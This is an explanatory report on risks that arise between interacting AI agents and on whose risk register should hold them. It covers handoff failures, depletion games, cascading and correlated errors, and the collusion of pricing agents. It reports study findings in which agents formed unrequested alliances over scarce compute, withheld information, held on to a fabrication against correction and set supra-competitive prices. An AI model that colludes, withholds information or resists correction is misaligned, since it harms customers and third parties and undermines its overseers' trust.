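# Whose Risk Register Should Hold the Risks That Arise Between AI Agents?

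## What are multi-agent interaction risks, and why does a register need an owner?

A multi-agent interaction risk is a risk of harm that arises because AI agents affect one another, and that nobody can find by examining each agent alone. An AI agent is an AI system that plans, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats, with limited human direction. Two or more agents that can affect what each other does or knows form a multi-agent system, whether or not anyone designed them to work together. Organisations usually track their risks in a risk register, a maintained list that records each risk's assessment, controls, status and owner. A register normally belongs to one organisation and covers its own affairs. Interaction risks arise between organisations, so it is unclear whose register should hold them.

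The question has become practical fairly quickly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) described groups of advanced agents as relatively rare. Eighteen months later, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an Australian government-funded framework, described organisations with agents already in production, some of them dealing with unknown counterparties on the open internet.

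Suppose two hospital groups each give an AI agent the job of ordering surgical gloves from the same regional wholesaler, which has 100 pallets for the month. Each group uses about 20 pallets a month, and so does a small clinic nearby. The hospital groups are the deployers, the organisations that put an agent to work and set its task and permissions. Both set their agents to buy early if the wholesaler's stock is falling, but never to take more than 60 pallets in a month. Each group tests its agent against past ordering data, and both agents pass. In the first month with both agents live, each agent's orders lower the visible stock, which triggers more early orders from the other. Together they try to buy 120 pallets, which empties the warehouse and leaves none for the clinic.

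Even taken together, these organizations' risk registers would not describe how the glove shortage came about. Neither hospital group had much reason to record it, since its own storeroom is full. The wholesaler may have an entry about surges in demand, and the clinic may have one about supplier failure. The developer, which trained and supplied the model inside the agents, knows nothing about gloves.

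### What a register and a hazard log contain

The international standards body ISO defined a risk register in 2009 as a "record of information about identified risks", a definition quoted on the *Risk Register* page of the IADC Lexicon, a drilling industry glossary. The definition doesn't specify which fields a register should contain. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, provides a template with twelve. NIST wrote the template for cybersecurity, but little in it is specific to that subject. The right-hand column below shows what the first hospital group might have written if someone there had anticipated the glove problem.

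| Field | What goes in it | The first hospital group's entry |
|---|---|---|
| ID | A sequential number | 47 |
| Priority | How critical the entry is relative to others | Low |
| Description | A short scenario: source, event, what it affects, result | Our ordering agent and another buyer's agent empty the wholesaler's stock |
| Category | A theme for grouping entries | Supply chain |
| Likelihood | The chance of the scenario before any further response | Unknown; depends on the other buyer's agent |
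| Impact | The consequences without any further response | Slight for us, serious for the clinic |
| Exposure rating | Likelihood combined with impact | Not calculable |
| Response type | The kind of treatment | Reduce the likelihood |
| Response cost | An estimate | A smaller safety stock |
| Response description | What the organisation will do | Cut our agent's limit from 60 pallets to 40 |
| Owner | The party who answers for the risk | Head of procurement |
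| Status | Current condition and next steps | Open |

Several rows already have problems. The likelihood depends on a purchasing rule that the first group has never seen. The impact falls mostly on somebody else, while NIST's template covers impact on the organisation and the enterprise above it. The response also fails, because 40 pallets for one agent and 60 for the other still add up to 100. To protect the clinic alone, the first group would have to cut its limit to 20, giving up its whole safety margin while the other group kept its own.

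Safety engineers keep a closely related record, the hazard log, which starts from hazards (sources of potential harm) instead of from an organisation's objectives. The British defence ministry's procedure, ASEMS Online's *Hazard Log* (2022), calls for the continual recording of hazards, accidents and accident sequences. For the American equivalent, Thacker (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, lists eight required items:

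- the hazard
- the mishaps, actual or potential, that go with it
- risk assessments at several stages
- the mitigation measures that people have identified
- the measures they have selected
- the hazard's status
- verification that the risk has fallen
- a record of who accepted the risk that remains

The causal factor and the person who must act are optional in that standard. A hazard log from the NHS, Britain's health service, has columns for possible causes and for the "owner of the residual risk", meaning the risk left over after risk treatment.

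The way engineers phrase a hazard is probably the most useful part of this tradition for interaction risks. Thacker recommends describing the source, the mechanism and the outcome, as in damage to a ship from hitting an object because of poor visibility. In the glove case, the source is a finite stock, the mechanism is two agents each buying early in response to the other, and the outcome is a clinic without gloves. The mechanism is the part that no single organisation's register included.

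### What makes someone a risk owner

ISO Guide 73, the 2009 vocabulary, defines a risk owner as a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk", as quoted on the IADC Lexicon's *Risk Owner* page. ISO replaced that vocabulary in 2022 with ISO 31073, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Risk Management* (2022). The new definition drops only the "a" before "risk", and the new vocabulary has no entry for "risk register".

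ISO's general guideline, ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), does not list "risk owner" among its defined terms. It uses the phrase in an instruction to top management to identify the individuals who have "the accountability and authority to manage risk". The instruction therefore refers to individuals, whereas the vocabularies also allow an entity to be an owner. All three texts require an owner to have both accountability and authority. NIST's template is looser because it describes the owner as a designated party "responsible and accountable" for the risk and does not mention authority.

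The difference between accountability and authority matters a good deal when agents belong to different organisations. Accountability is easy to assign by putting a name in a column. Someone with authority over the glove problem could change both agents' limits, or hold back stock for the clinic. ISO's instruction to top management assumes that one top management has authority over everyone concerned, but two separate hospital groups have no such management in common.

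The wholesaler comes closest, since it could ration its gloves without changing anyone's agent. But it has authority only over its own warehouse, and agents that hit a ration there can move to the next supplier and repeat the pattern. The developer could change how its model responds to falling stock, but only for customers of that model, and without knowing what limits those customers have set.

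Some interaction risks have a suitable owner, but ownership becomes a problem when the agents belong to different organisations. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers by how much common governance the agents have. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can change any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, and none can act alone on the whole system. Open environments have no central authority. If a hospital group's own six agents compete for the same gloves, whoever manages those agents can own the interaction risk.

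### A test for an interaction risk

A risk is an interaction risk, rather than an ordinary fault in one agent, if the harm is possible even when every agent behaves as its own specification says, but not when only one of the agents is running.

For the glove shortage, the answer to both questions is yes. Neither agent broke its rule. If only one agent had been running and the other hospital group had ordered its usual 20 pallets by hand, the hospitals would have bought at most 80 pallets, leaving the clinic its 20. If one agent's limit had been 100 pallets, it could have emptied the warehouse alone, and the risk would have been an ordinary one belonging to that agent's deployer.

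Even a careful deployer would have struggled to know how much lower to set the limit, because the safe level depends on how many agents are buying, which a deployer usually has no means of finding out. Once the clinic has its 20 pallets, 80 are left to share, so with *n* agents buying, the safe limit for each is 80/*n*, or 40 pallets for two agents, 26 for three and 20 for four. The number *n* isn't a property of any one agent, and it changes whenever another hospital switches an agent on. A limit that was safe last month can therefore become unsafe without any change to the agent that has it, so examining that agent more closely doesn't help.

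The test is harder to apply to a cascading failure, in which a failure in one agent or service causes failures in others in turn. Such a failure often starts with a real fault, so the answer to the first question seems to be no. It is better to ask whether the agents further along pass the error on while doing what their specifications say. If they do, the spread is an interaction risk even though the original error was not.

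Correlated failure is harder to classify. Many agents can fail at once because they share a model, a data source or a tool, even if they never affect one another. Each fault would exist with only one agent running, and only the size of the total harm depends on the others, so correlated failure does not strictly meet the test for an interaction risk. It should still be considered alongside interaction risks, because a deployer cannot tell from its own agent how many others would fail at the same time.

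The test also applies outside AI. Human buyers empty warehouses too, and Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the factors behind these failures are not specific to AI systems. But they argue that AI agents differ enough from people and companies to produce different cases and call for different remedies. For example, they point out that software is easy to copy, so a single trained model can be at work in millions of places.

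### Three failure modes and seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues give the most developed classification of these risks. Their criterion is slightly broader than the test above because it includes risks that are much harder to handle, or different in kind, when there are several agents. It excludes risks that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system.

"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" classifies failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' goals agree. Miscoordination occurs when people want agents to cooperate and the agents share a goal but fail to coordinate. For example, two self-driving cars both try to clear a path for an ambulance, but one follows a convention of pulling right and the other of pulling left, so together they block the road. Conflict occurs when people want agents to cooperate but the agents' goals differ.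 Collusion occurs when agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market. The standard example is pricing agents that settle on high prices.

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" broadly, for any outcome among parties with partly different interests that falls short of the Pareto frontier, meaning that at least one party could have done better without anyone else doing worse. They include the depletion of a common resource. The glove shortage is therefore a conflict in their sense, although neither agent targeted the other. The hospitals needed 20 pallets each, and they could have left 20 for the clinic without giving up any they used.

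Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They warn that conflict and collusion may worsen, because these risks come from the agents' goals, which more capable agents may pursue to worse effect. At a periodic review, a reviewer might reasonably lower the rating of a miscoordination risk because models have improved, but shouldn't lower the rating of a collusion risk for that reason.

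Beneath the failure modes lie seven risk factors, conditions that can lead to any of the three. Hammond and colleagues say that the list may be incomplete and that its items overlap. Applied to the ordering agents, the factors look like this:

| Risk factor | What it means | Example with ordering agents |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents hold private information | Neither agent has data on the other hospital's full storeroom, so both buy against a shortage that doesn't exist |
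| Network effects | A small change in agents or their connections alters the whole group's behaviour | One wrong stock figure passes from agent to agent until every buyer relies on it |
| Selection pressures | Training, or users' choices, favour undesirable behaviour | Hospitals keep the agents that never run out, and those are the ones that hoard |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to each other create feedback loops | Each early order lowers the visible stock and triggers the next early order |
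| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make promises that others can rely on | Both hospitals would be content with 40 pallets, but neither agent can count on the other to stop there |
| Emergent agency | Harmless parts combine into something with new goals or abilities | Agents that pool order data end up acting as one buyer, large enough to dictate terms |
| Multi-agent security | Several agents together create new openings for attack | An attacker sends one agent a false shortage notice, and the agents forward it to each other |

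Hammond and colleagues offer a taxonomy but give no likelihoods. They say that learning how likely and how severe these risks are will take new testing methods, because developers build and test today's systems in isolation. Their case studies, which mix experiments with real events, show that a mechanism can operate, but not how often it will operate among deployed agents. Someone filling in NIST's template could take the description and category fields almost directly from the taxonomy, but would have to leave the likelihood, and therefore the exposure rating, blank.

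### Why private firms tend to leave these risks alone

Many interaction risks are collective action problems, in which everyone gains if all show restraint, but each party does better by leaving the restraint to others. Hammond and colleagues classify these failures as conflicts. Ordinary economic reasoning predicts that private firms will do too little about them.

Suppose *n* firms run agents in the same market, and any harm falls evenly on all of them. A control costs one firm *c* and lowers the total expected harm by *h*. That firm saves only *h/n*, so it has a financial reason to act only if *h* is greater than *nc*, although the firms as a group gain whenever *h* is greater than *c*. With ten firms, a control that costs £10,000 and prevents £50,000 of harm saves the firm that pays for it £5,000, so a firm counting only its own money will not adopt it. Yet if all ten adopted the control,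 each would pay £10,000 and save £50,000. A firm saves even less from its own control when part of the harm falls outside the group, for instance on a clinic.

The same reasoning applies to keeping a record. Finding an interaction risk takes staff time and perhaps joint testing, and much of the benefit goes to other firms. Writing the entry is also unattractive because it leaves the firm with a documented problem that it can't fix alone.

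How strongly the argument applies depends on the kind of failure. In miscoordination, the firms' interests agree, so each firm wants to follow a common convention once it exists, but the work of establishing it may go unfunded. Collusion is the worst case, because the sellers profit from it. ISO's vocabulary covers gains as well as losses, and the Bureau of Indian Standards text notes that an opportunity for one party may be a threat to another. Legal exposure aside, a seller applying those definitions literally could list persistently high prices as an opportunity.

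Neglect is still not inevitable, because a firm that bears most of the harm itself has reason enough to act, and contracts can shift costs onto whoever causes them. ISO also tells organisations to weigh their obligations, voluntary commitments and stakeholders' views alongside economics when they choose risk treatments. Still, Reid and colleagues, who also write for researchers and deployers, give policymakers a map of the coordination gaps that neither single organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close.

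### Unnoticed, unowned and uncontrolled

People who complain that a risk is "missing from the register" may mean any of three situations, each of which needs a different remedy.

The risk may go unnoticed. Before the first month of the glove case, nobody knew both agents' limits, so nobody could have added them up. Each register looked complete to its keeper. Better forms and stricter ownership rules would not have helped, because the keepers lacked information about both limits, or a test that included both agents.

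A risk can also lack an owner after someone has noticed it. An analyst at the wholesaler might spot the pattern and write to both hospital groups, and each might truthfully reply that its agent is within its limit. All the parties would then know of the risk, but nobody would be named as its owner. ISO 31000 partly addresses this. Under its guidelines, organisations should identify risks whether or not they control the sources, and should record a risk and keep it under review even when they have no treatment for it. A hospital group that followed this guidance would at least record the risk. It would then have to name an owner, and the standard doesn't explain how to choose someone with authority over another organisation's agent.

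Lastly, the risk may have an owner who cannot control it. The first hospital group names its head of procurement, who reviews the entry every quarter, cuts the group's own limit and writes to the other group. Splitting responsibility can work well inside one organisation. Under the Australian Department of Finance's *RMG 211*, guidance for government bodies, risk owners are accountable for managing, monitoring, reporting and escalating a risk, while separate control owners put the controls in place and maintain them. If a control owner there doesn't cooperate, the risk owner can escalate to someone senior to both. The head of procurement can escalate only as far as the hospital group's own board, which has no say over the other group's agent either. An auditor would have trouble spotting the problem because every field in the entry is filled in. The remedy is to move the entry to someone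 with the necessary authority, or to create that authority by contract or regulation.

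## How do agents that each work as intended fail together?

Whoever takes over the glove entry needs to know what caused the shortage, because the right control depends on the mechanism. Rationing the wholesaler's stock would prevent two agents from emptying the warehouse between them, but it wouldn't help if one agent misunderstood another's order. Four mechanisms recur in the research: miscoordination at a handoff, depletion of a shared resource, cascading failure and correlated failure.

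Engineers knew about this problem long before language models. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) draws on their work to argue that accidents can arise among controllers that each work as designed. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an earlier report from the institute where Reid and colleagues work, suggests one reason is that each agent has only partial information. The people who supervise each agent also have only partial information, so who can record a failure mechanism depends on how much of it they can see from inside one organisation.

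### A handoff that leaves something out

In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks the company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney and two nights near the venue. The chatbot passes the request, in plain English, to a second agent that makes bookings. The request is accurate but omits the departure city and the class of travel. The booking agent fills both gaps with its usual assumption that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

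Neither agent malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. The chatbot passed on what the contractor had told it, and the booking agent's assumption is usually right. A form that required a departure airport would have held up the booking until someone entered one. Reid and colleagues therefore rate structured handoffs, meaning messages in a fixed format that software can check for missing information, among the most effective controls.

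One company runs both agents here, so its staff can compare the two logs. If the booking agent belonged to a travel firm instead, the company's staff would find an accurate request in their log, and the travel firm's staff would find a valid booking in theirs. The contractor would complain to both about the ticket, but the cause would be harder to find. The departure city is missing from one log and assumed in the other, and only someone with both logs would notice.

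Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, tried to measure how common such failures are. They collected 1,642 logs from seven software frameworks for building teams of agents on large language models (LLMs). Human experts identified 14 failure modes, and a language model then labelled the logs using that list. About 32% of the failures fell into a group the researchers call inter-agent misalignment. The rest were faults in the system's design or in how finished work was checked. In one run, a supervising agent told another agent to log in to a phone app with an email address. The second agent had found in the app's documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but it didn't tell the supervisor, and the login failed.

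Reid and colleagues use the one-in-three figure to support a statement that communication failures are among the most common in agentic deployments, but it comes from benchmark tasks run on models of GPT-4o's generation, with one team controlling every agent. The figure is a share of failures, not a failure rate, so it can't be used in the likelihood field of a register. The largest component, about 13 of the 32 percentage points, is agents acting at odds with their own stated reasoning, which an agent could do with no other agent present. Failing to ask for clarification and drifting off the task together make up about 14 points, and withholding information, as in the phone case, makes up less than one. Handoffs themselves probably account for much less than a third of failures.

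*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that interaction itself does damage. The paper classifies 3,211 failed runs in which agents discussed a problem over several rounds, on subjects from medicine to finance. Failures to correct an error or to reach a sound joint decision outweighed isolated mistakes made in the first round, and many failures appeared only after the agents had seen one another's answers. Sometimes the group suppressed a correct minority answer, even though the agent that gave it would have passed if tested alone.

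Clearer instructions help, but making very vague instructions only somewhat clearer can make agents do worse. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran controlled simulations of 15 such risks and found that agents with fixed roles did worst when their tasks were moderately ambiguous. The agents followed instructions when tasks were very clear and adapted when they were very vague, but when instructions were partial, their efforts to adapt conflicted with their assigned roles. The Sydney request gave partial instructions, as do many ordinary business messages.

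### A shared stock that runs out

The two ordering agents emptied the glove warehouse in one month. Overuse is harder to notice when the resource renews itself, as the fish do in GovSim, a simulated fishery that *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced to test language models.

Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch. The agents then learn what the others took and can talk. The remaining fish double each month, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below five tons, fishing ends for good. A run counts as a survival if the lake lasts 12 months.

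The safe total from a full lake is 50 tons a month, or 10 for each of the five agents. An agent fishing alone could take 12 tons a month forever. But if four agents take 10 tons each, the fifth takes 12, and none of them adjusts, the lake starts successive months with 100, 96, 88, 72 and 40 tons, and the agents empty it in the fifth month when they try to take 52. If all five take 12 tons, they empty it in the third month.

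If five companies ran those agents, each company's log would show four months of full catches and then a collapse. Someone measuring the whole lake would have had a warning after the first month, when the stock recovered to 96 instead of 100. GovSim's agents have the advantage of seeing one another's catches and being able to negotiate, whereas the two hospital groups' ordering agents could do neither.

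Even so, the 2024 models did badly. The best of the 15, GPT-4o, sustained the resource in 53% of runs, and most of the others never did. Piatti and colleagues thought the models failed mainly because they couldn't work out how their own catches would affect the group in the long term. Communication reduced overuse by 21%. Adding a newcomer with instructions to maximise its own profit cut GPT-4o's survival rate from 53% to 33%.

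Newer results are more mixed. In a similar game in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), every model tested kept the resource going. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, used a harsher fishery, where each agent needs seven units of fish a round and drops out permanently if it can't cover that from its catch or savings.

| Game | Models | Runs that lasted all 12 rounds | Runs that lasted and in which nobody starved |
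|---|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues, three scenarios | GPT-4o, the best of 15 | 53% | Not part of the game |
| *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, plain game | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 | 100% for each | Not part of the game |
| Rehm, plenty of fish | Eight, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini | 72.5% | 52.5% |
| Rehm, just enough fish | The same eight | 20% | 5% |
| Rehm, too few fish | The same eight | 20% | 0% |

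GPT-4o went from 53% to 100% between two games, so the rules and instructions must matter a good deal, as well as the model. The zero in the last row is partly due to a shortage, since that lake ends up yielding 28 units a round for agents that need 35, and only savings could cover the difference. The row above is more informative, because the supply over the whole game exactly matches what the agents need, yet they still nearly always lost at least one agent. Someone rating a depletion risk would do well to find out how much spare supply the resource has before asking which model the agents run on.

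Rehm also let the agents write binding rules and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, the share of runs in which nobody starved rose from 52.5% to 75%, but the gain was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When fish were scarce, the rules made almost no difference.

Scarcity can also lead agents to form alliances that nobody asked for. Huang and colleagues set three profit-seeking agents to compete for one computer chip. Each agent's job had a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage, so the three jobs needed 30 hours, but only 20 cheap hours were available. An agent that finished a stage could move another agent to the head of the queue. In four of six trials the first agent used this power, always to move the third agent ahead of the second. When using it was free, the first and third agents tended to use up all the cheap hours and finish,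 while the second could not complete its job.

Six trials are too few to estimate a rate, and the harm is less clear than it looks. If the three agents had kept to the queue, all would have finished the first stage after 18 hours. The two hours left at the lower price were too few for a second stage, and no agent could have afford one at the higher price, since it would have cost $600 and each had $500. With the alliance, two jobs were finished instead of none. The second agent's deployer would see an unlucky place in the queue, while someone watching all three agents would see the alliance and have to decide whether to stop it.

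### An error that spreads

How far a cascading failure spreads depends on how many further errors each error causes. Suppose an agent sends a wrong stock figure to three other agents, each of which has a 30% chance of accepting it and passing it on to three more. Each error then causes *R* = 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 further errors on average. Those cause 0.81 more, and so on, so the expected size of the cascade, counting the original error, is

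1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1/(1 − *R*), provided that *R* is below 1.

The average cascade has two errors at *R* = 0.5, ten at 0.9, and twenty at 0.95, so small changes matter most when *R* is already high. In the stock example, a fourth recipient for each message would raise *R* to 1.2, where the formula stops applying and an error can keep spreading until there are no more agents to affect. The team that added the recipient would see the change as a routine decision to share data with one more customer.

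Cascades also vary widely around the average. With three recipients, the chance that all of them reject the error is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so about a third of errors spread no further, while others pass through many agents. A team that saw a few of its own errors stop early might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that they were harmless. Each recipient's staff would see one bad input, and only someone following the figure from firm to firm would count ten. The formula assumes that *R* stays constant and that errors keep reaching new agents. Real networks overlap and loop back, so the formula works better as a guide to sensitivity than as a forecast.

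There is little evidence about the size of *R* among language-model agents. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which a planner, an executor and a critic worked in sequence and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. They also describe the AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage in which agents from several companies share a digital environment. Agents there accepted one fabrication, came to treat it as fact and then resisted correction. In both cases a single organisation ran the whole system and could inspect all of it.

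The standard case from a real market predates language models. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an investment firm used an algorithm to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. This raised the volume, which made the algorithm sell faster. In one 14-second stretch these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points before an automatic five-second pause in futures trading stopped the loop, and prices recovered most of the loss within about half an hour.

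That account of the Flash Crash comes from a joint report by the two US market regulators. The investment firm's algorithm had kept to its volume target, and each high-frequency firm had kept its holdings small, as it meant to. Nobody at any of these firms could have seen the loop in their own orders. The crash is an imperfect example of programs working as intended, because a British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing deceptive orders in the same market, and US authorities said those orders contributed to the crash.

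### Many agents failing on the same day

Correlated failures, unlike cascades, can happen without any connection between agents. Take ten agents that never exchange a message, each of which fails on 1% of days. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰, which works out to about once every 270 million billion years. Suppose instead that a tenth of each agent's failures come from a model that all ten share. The model fails on 0.1% of days, and every agent fails when it does, so all ten fail together about once in 1,000 days, or a little under three years. Adding agents would not reduce this risk, because a hundred agents on that model would also fail together about once in 1,000 days. Reliability engineers call this a beta-factor calculation, where beta is the shared fraction of failures, here 0.1.

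Over those 1,000 days, each deployer would record about ten failures whether or not the agents shared a model. With a shared model, about one of those ten would be a failure common to all the agents, and the deployer's log wouldn't show which one. A deployer could study its own agent for years without learning beta, but someone who compared the failure dates from all ten deployers could estimate it fairly quickly.

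Studies of how often models make the same mistakes give a rough idea of the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer an average of 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random wrong answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

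Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they had different makers. A deployer can't always tell which models are alike. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. A deployer that bought from both to spread its risk would have gained almost nothing on those questions.

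Agreement on wrong answers is the chance that two models make the same mistake once both have failed. It can't be used as beta, because the calculation needs the chance that both fail in the first place. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) comes closer to measuring that. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of its 15 models answered correctly, so all 15 failed on the other 1.6%, or about one question in 60. If each model had been wrong half the time and their errors had been independent, all 15 would have failed on about one question in 33,000. Some of the difference presumably comes from questions that are hard for anyone. The models that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Polling several models is a common safeguard, but a majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

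Shared judgements can do harm even when no single decision looks wrong. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm uses a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. With language models, about 20% got none. Careful human recruiters would also agree about many weak applicants, so not all of that 20% is error. But a recruiter at one firm would see an ordinary rejection, and only someone with all 20 shortlists could identify the applicants whom every firm had rejected.

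### Shared models and shared trading rules

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) found that spreading agents across more models did nothing to reduce the worst market-wide falls in a simulated stock market, although the beta-factor arithmetic suggests that it should help.

In the simulation, each investor has an AI agent that forms a view of the market, adjusts the investor's holdings, runs an automatic risk check and trades. The background market uses the daily returns of 20 large US companies from 1990 to 2022, and the agents' trades push prices up or down. Half the agents cut their holdings when market volatility passes a target. Three in ten halve their holdings once their investor has lost more than 15%. In the main version, the agents manage 5% of the market, which is an assumption, not an estimate.

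Kohli based the spread of models on real figures. In September 2026 one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use. The usual index of concentration, *H*, adds up the squares of the providers' shares, which here gives 0.66. Kohli also assumed that a proportion *h* = 0.4 of the variation in agents' views is personal to the investor. Of the rest, a proportion *ρ* = 0.48 is common to all models, a figure that comes from trading experiments with language models. However many investors there are, their views then vary like those of

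1/[(1 − *h*)(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)*H*)] = 1/[0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66)] ≈ 2

independent people. Even with a very large number of equal providers, the figure would rise only to about 3.5.

However, concentration among fewer providers didn't make market-wide sell-offs worse. Kohli measured how far the agents' own trading pushed the market down over five days, at a level that only the worst 1% of periods exceeded. That figure rose from 0.62% of market value when agents managed 1% of the market to 1.41% at a 5% share and 2.16% at a 15% share, but it hardly changed with the number of providers. Among agents that traded strongly on their views, it was lower with a single provider (1.44%) than with fully independent views (2.05%).

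An agent that favours one company usually sells shares in another to buy it, so agents with the same view crowd into the same companies without selling the market as a whole. A market-wide fall requires many agents to cut their holdings at once, and the risk rules make them do that. The apparent benefit of a single provider largely disappeared when Kohli dropped the assumption that each extra trade in the same direction moves the price less than the one before, so it is safer to conclude that using one has no effect.

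Changing the rules worked much better than changing the models:

| Change to the simulated market | Effect on the worst market-wide falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers instead of one dominant provider | +0.2%, give or take 5 points |
| Random noise in each agent's views, at the highest level tried | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| Different risk-rule settings for different agents | −52% |
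| Spread trades and different settings, plus a cap on agents' trading in a rush | −63% |

Timing also mattered. Agents that checked risk daily and traded at once produced falls 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as those produced by a traditional automated adviser with the same views but only monthly reviews of each investor, though the uncertainty around those ratios is wide.

The agents did more damage by reacting together to the same signal than by setting one another off. Kohli also derives the cascade formula for prices, where *R* is the further fall that each fall triggers through selling. In a deliberately extreme version, where every agent had risk rules and the agents managed 20% of the market, the estimated *R* reached only 0.06, which would enlarge a fall by about 6%. In the terms of the earlier arithmetic, the shared risk rules behave like a common cause that does not come from the model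 provider.

Concentration among providers matters when the model itself goes wrong. Kohli fed a false pessimistic signal to one provider's agents for five days. The market fell by an extra 1.05% at worst when that provider served 80% of agents, and by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When the false signal reached every provider, the fall was about 1.2% however many providers there were. A register therefore needs separate entries for a faulty model and for synchronised selling, because more providers would reduce the first risk and leave the second unchanged.

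Kohli also replayed past crises with the agents added and found that sudden crashes were the main danger. At a 10% share of the market, the agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points, on top of a fall of about 40%. They made the low point of 2008 slightly shallower because they had sold early and then bought back.

Each platform in this market would see its risk rules protecting its customers as designed. An outside observer could miss the problem too, since annual volatility was 19.5% without agents and 19.7% with agents managing 15% of the market. In 80 simulated markets that Kohli held back for testing, an index built from the agents' combined trading predicted about 56% of the variation in later sell-offs. Provider concentration predicted none of it. Computing the index requires trading totals from every platform.

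These numbers come from one simulation, whose agents follow fixed rules instead of running language models. It also leaves out professional traders who might buy when the agents sell, or sell ahead of them. The contrast between models and rules is more believable than any single percentage, because the combined change to the rules reduced the worst falls by 59% to 70% under all 14 alternative sets of assumptions Kohli tried.

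### Evidence from real deployments

Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms, including online marketplaces, insurers and start-ups, about how they were using agents in mid-2026. The firms rarely connected agents to one another by design. Agents inside a company mostly did separate work and interacted, if at all, through a shared calendar, document or codebase. Agents that dealt with customers had narrow jobs, and when one passed a query to another it usually sent the full context, which makes a bad handoff unlikely. But consumers' own agents had begun to use companies' services, so a firm that built its agent for human customers may already be dealing with other people's agents without knowing it.

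Of the evidence above, only the Flash Crash involves actual harm that arose between programs deployed by separate organisations, and those programs followed fixed trading rules. The studies of handoffs used teams of agents under one researcher's control, and the work on depletion and synchronised selling comes from simulations. The error studies used real models, but tested them on set questions rather than in deployed agents.

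The lack of field cases is weak evidence that such failures are rare, because those affected would usually record them as something else. The company with the Sydney booking would record a wrong ticket, the clinic would record a supplier failure, and ten deployers of one faulty model would record ten separate incidents. In 2010 the regulators could demand trading records from everyone involved, and they still took almost five months to publish an explanation of an event that lasted about half an hour.

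## Can pricing agents raise prices without agreeing to?

A shortage or a market crash eventually gets noticed, but prices that settle a little too high may not, and the firms whose agents set them earn more. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. Human sellers sometimes manage this, but it requires watching rivals closely and resisting quick gains, both of which software can do easily.

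### Why undercutting may not pay

Suppose a second glove wholesaler opens near the first, and each lets an AI agent set its price once a week. If both agents charge a high price, each wholesaler makes £6,000 a week. If both charge a low price, as they would under ordinary competition, each makes £4,000. If only one cuts its price, it wins most of the orders and makes £9,000 that week, while the other makes £1,000.

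In a single week, cutting the price pays better whatever the other agent does. That changes if the game repeats and each agent follows a simple rule: charge the high price until the other cuts, then charge the low price for good. An agent that cuts now gains £3,000 this week and loses £2,000 in every later week. How much the later losses count depends on the weight *δ*, between 0 and 1, that the agent gives to next week's profit compared with this week's. In thousands of pounds, the high price is worth keeping if

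6 + 6*δ* + 6*δ*² + … ≥ 9 + 4*δ* + 4*δ*² + …

The left side adds up to 6/(1 − *δ*) and the right side to 9 + 4*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Multiplying both by 1 − *δ* gives 6 ≥ 9 − 5*δ*, so *δ* must be at least 0.6. In general,

*δ* ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit)/(deviation profit − competitive profit) = (9 − 6)/(9 − 4) = 0.6.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that both sellers must meet this condition, and that the threshold rises with the price they are trying to hold. A firm that discounts money at 5% a year gives next week's profit a weight of about 0.999, so firms will rarely be too impatient to sustain a high price.

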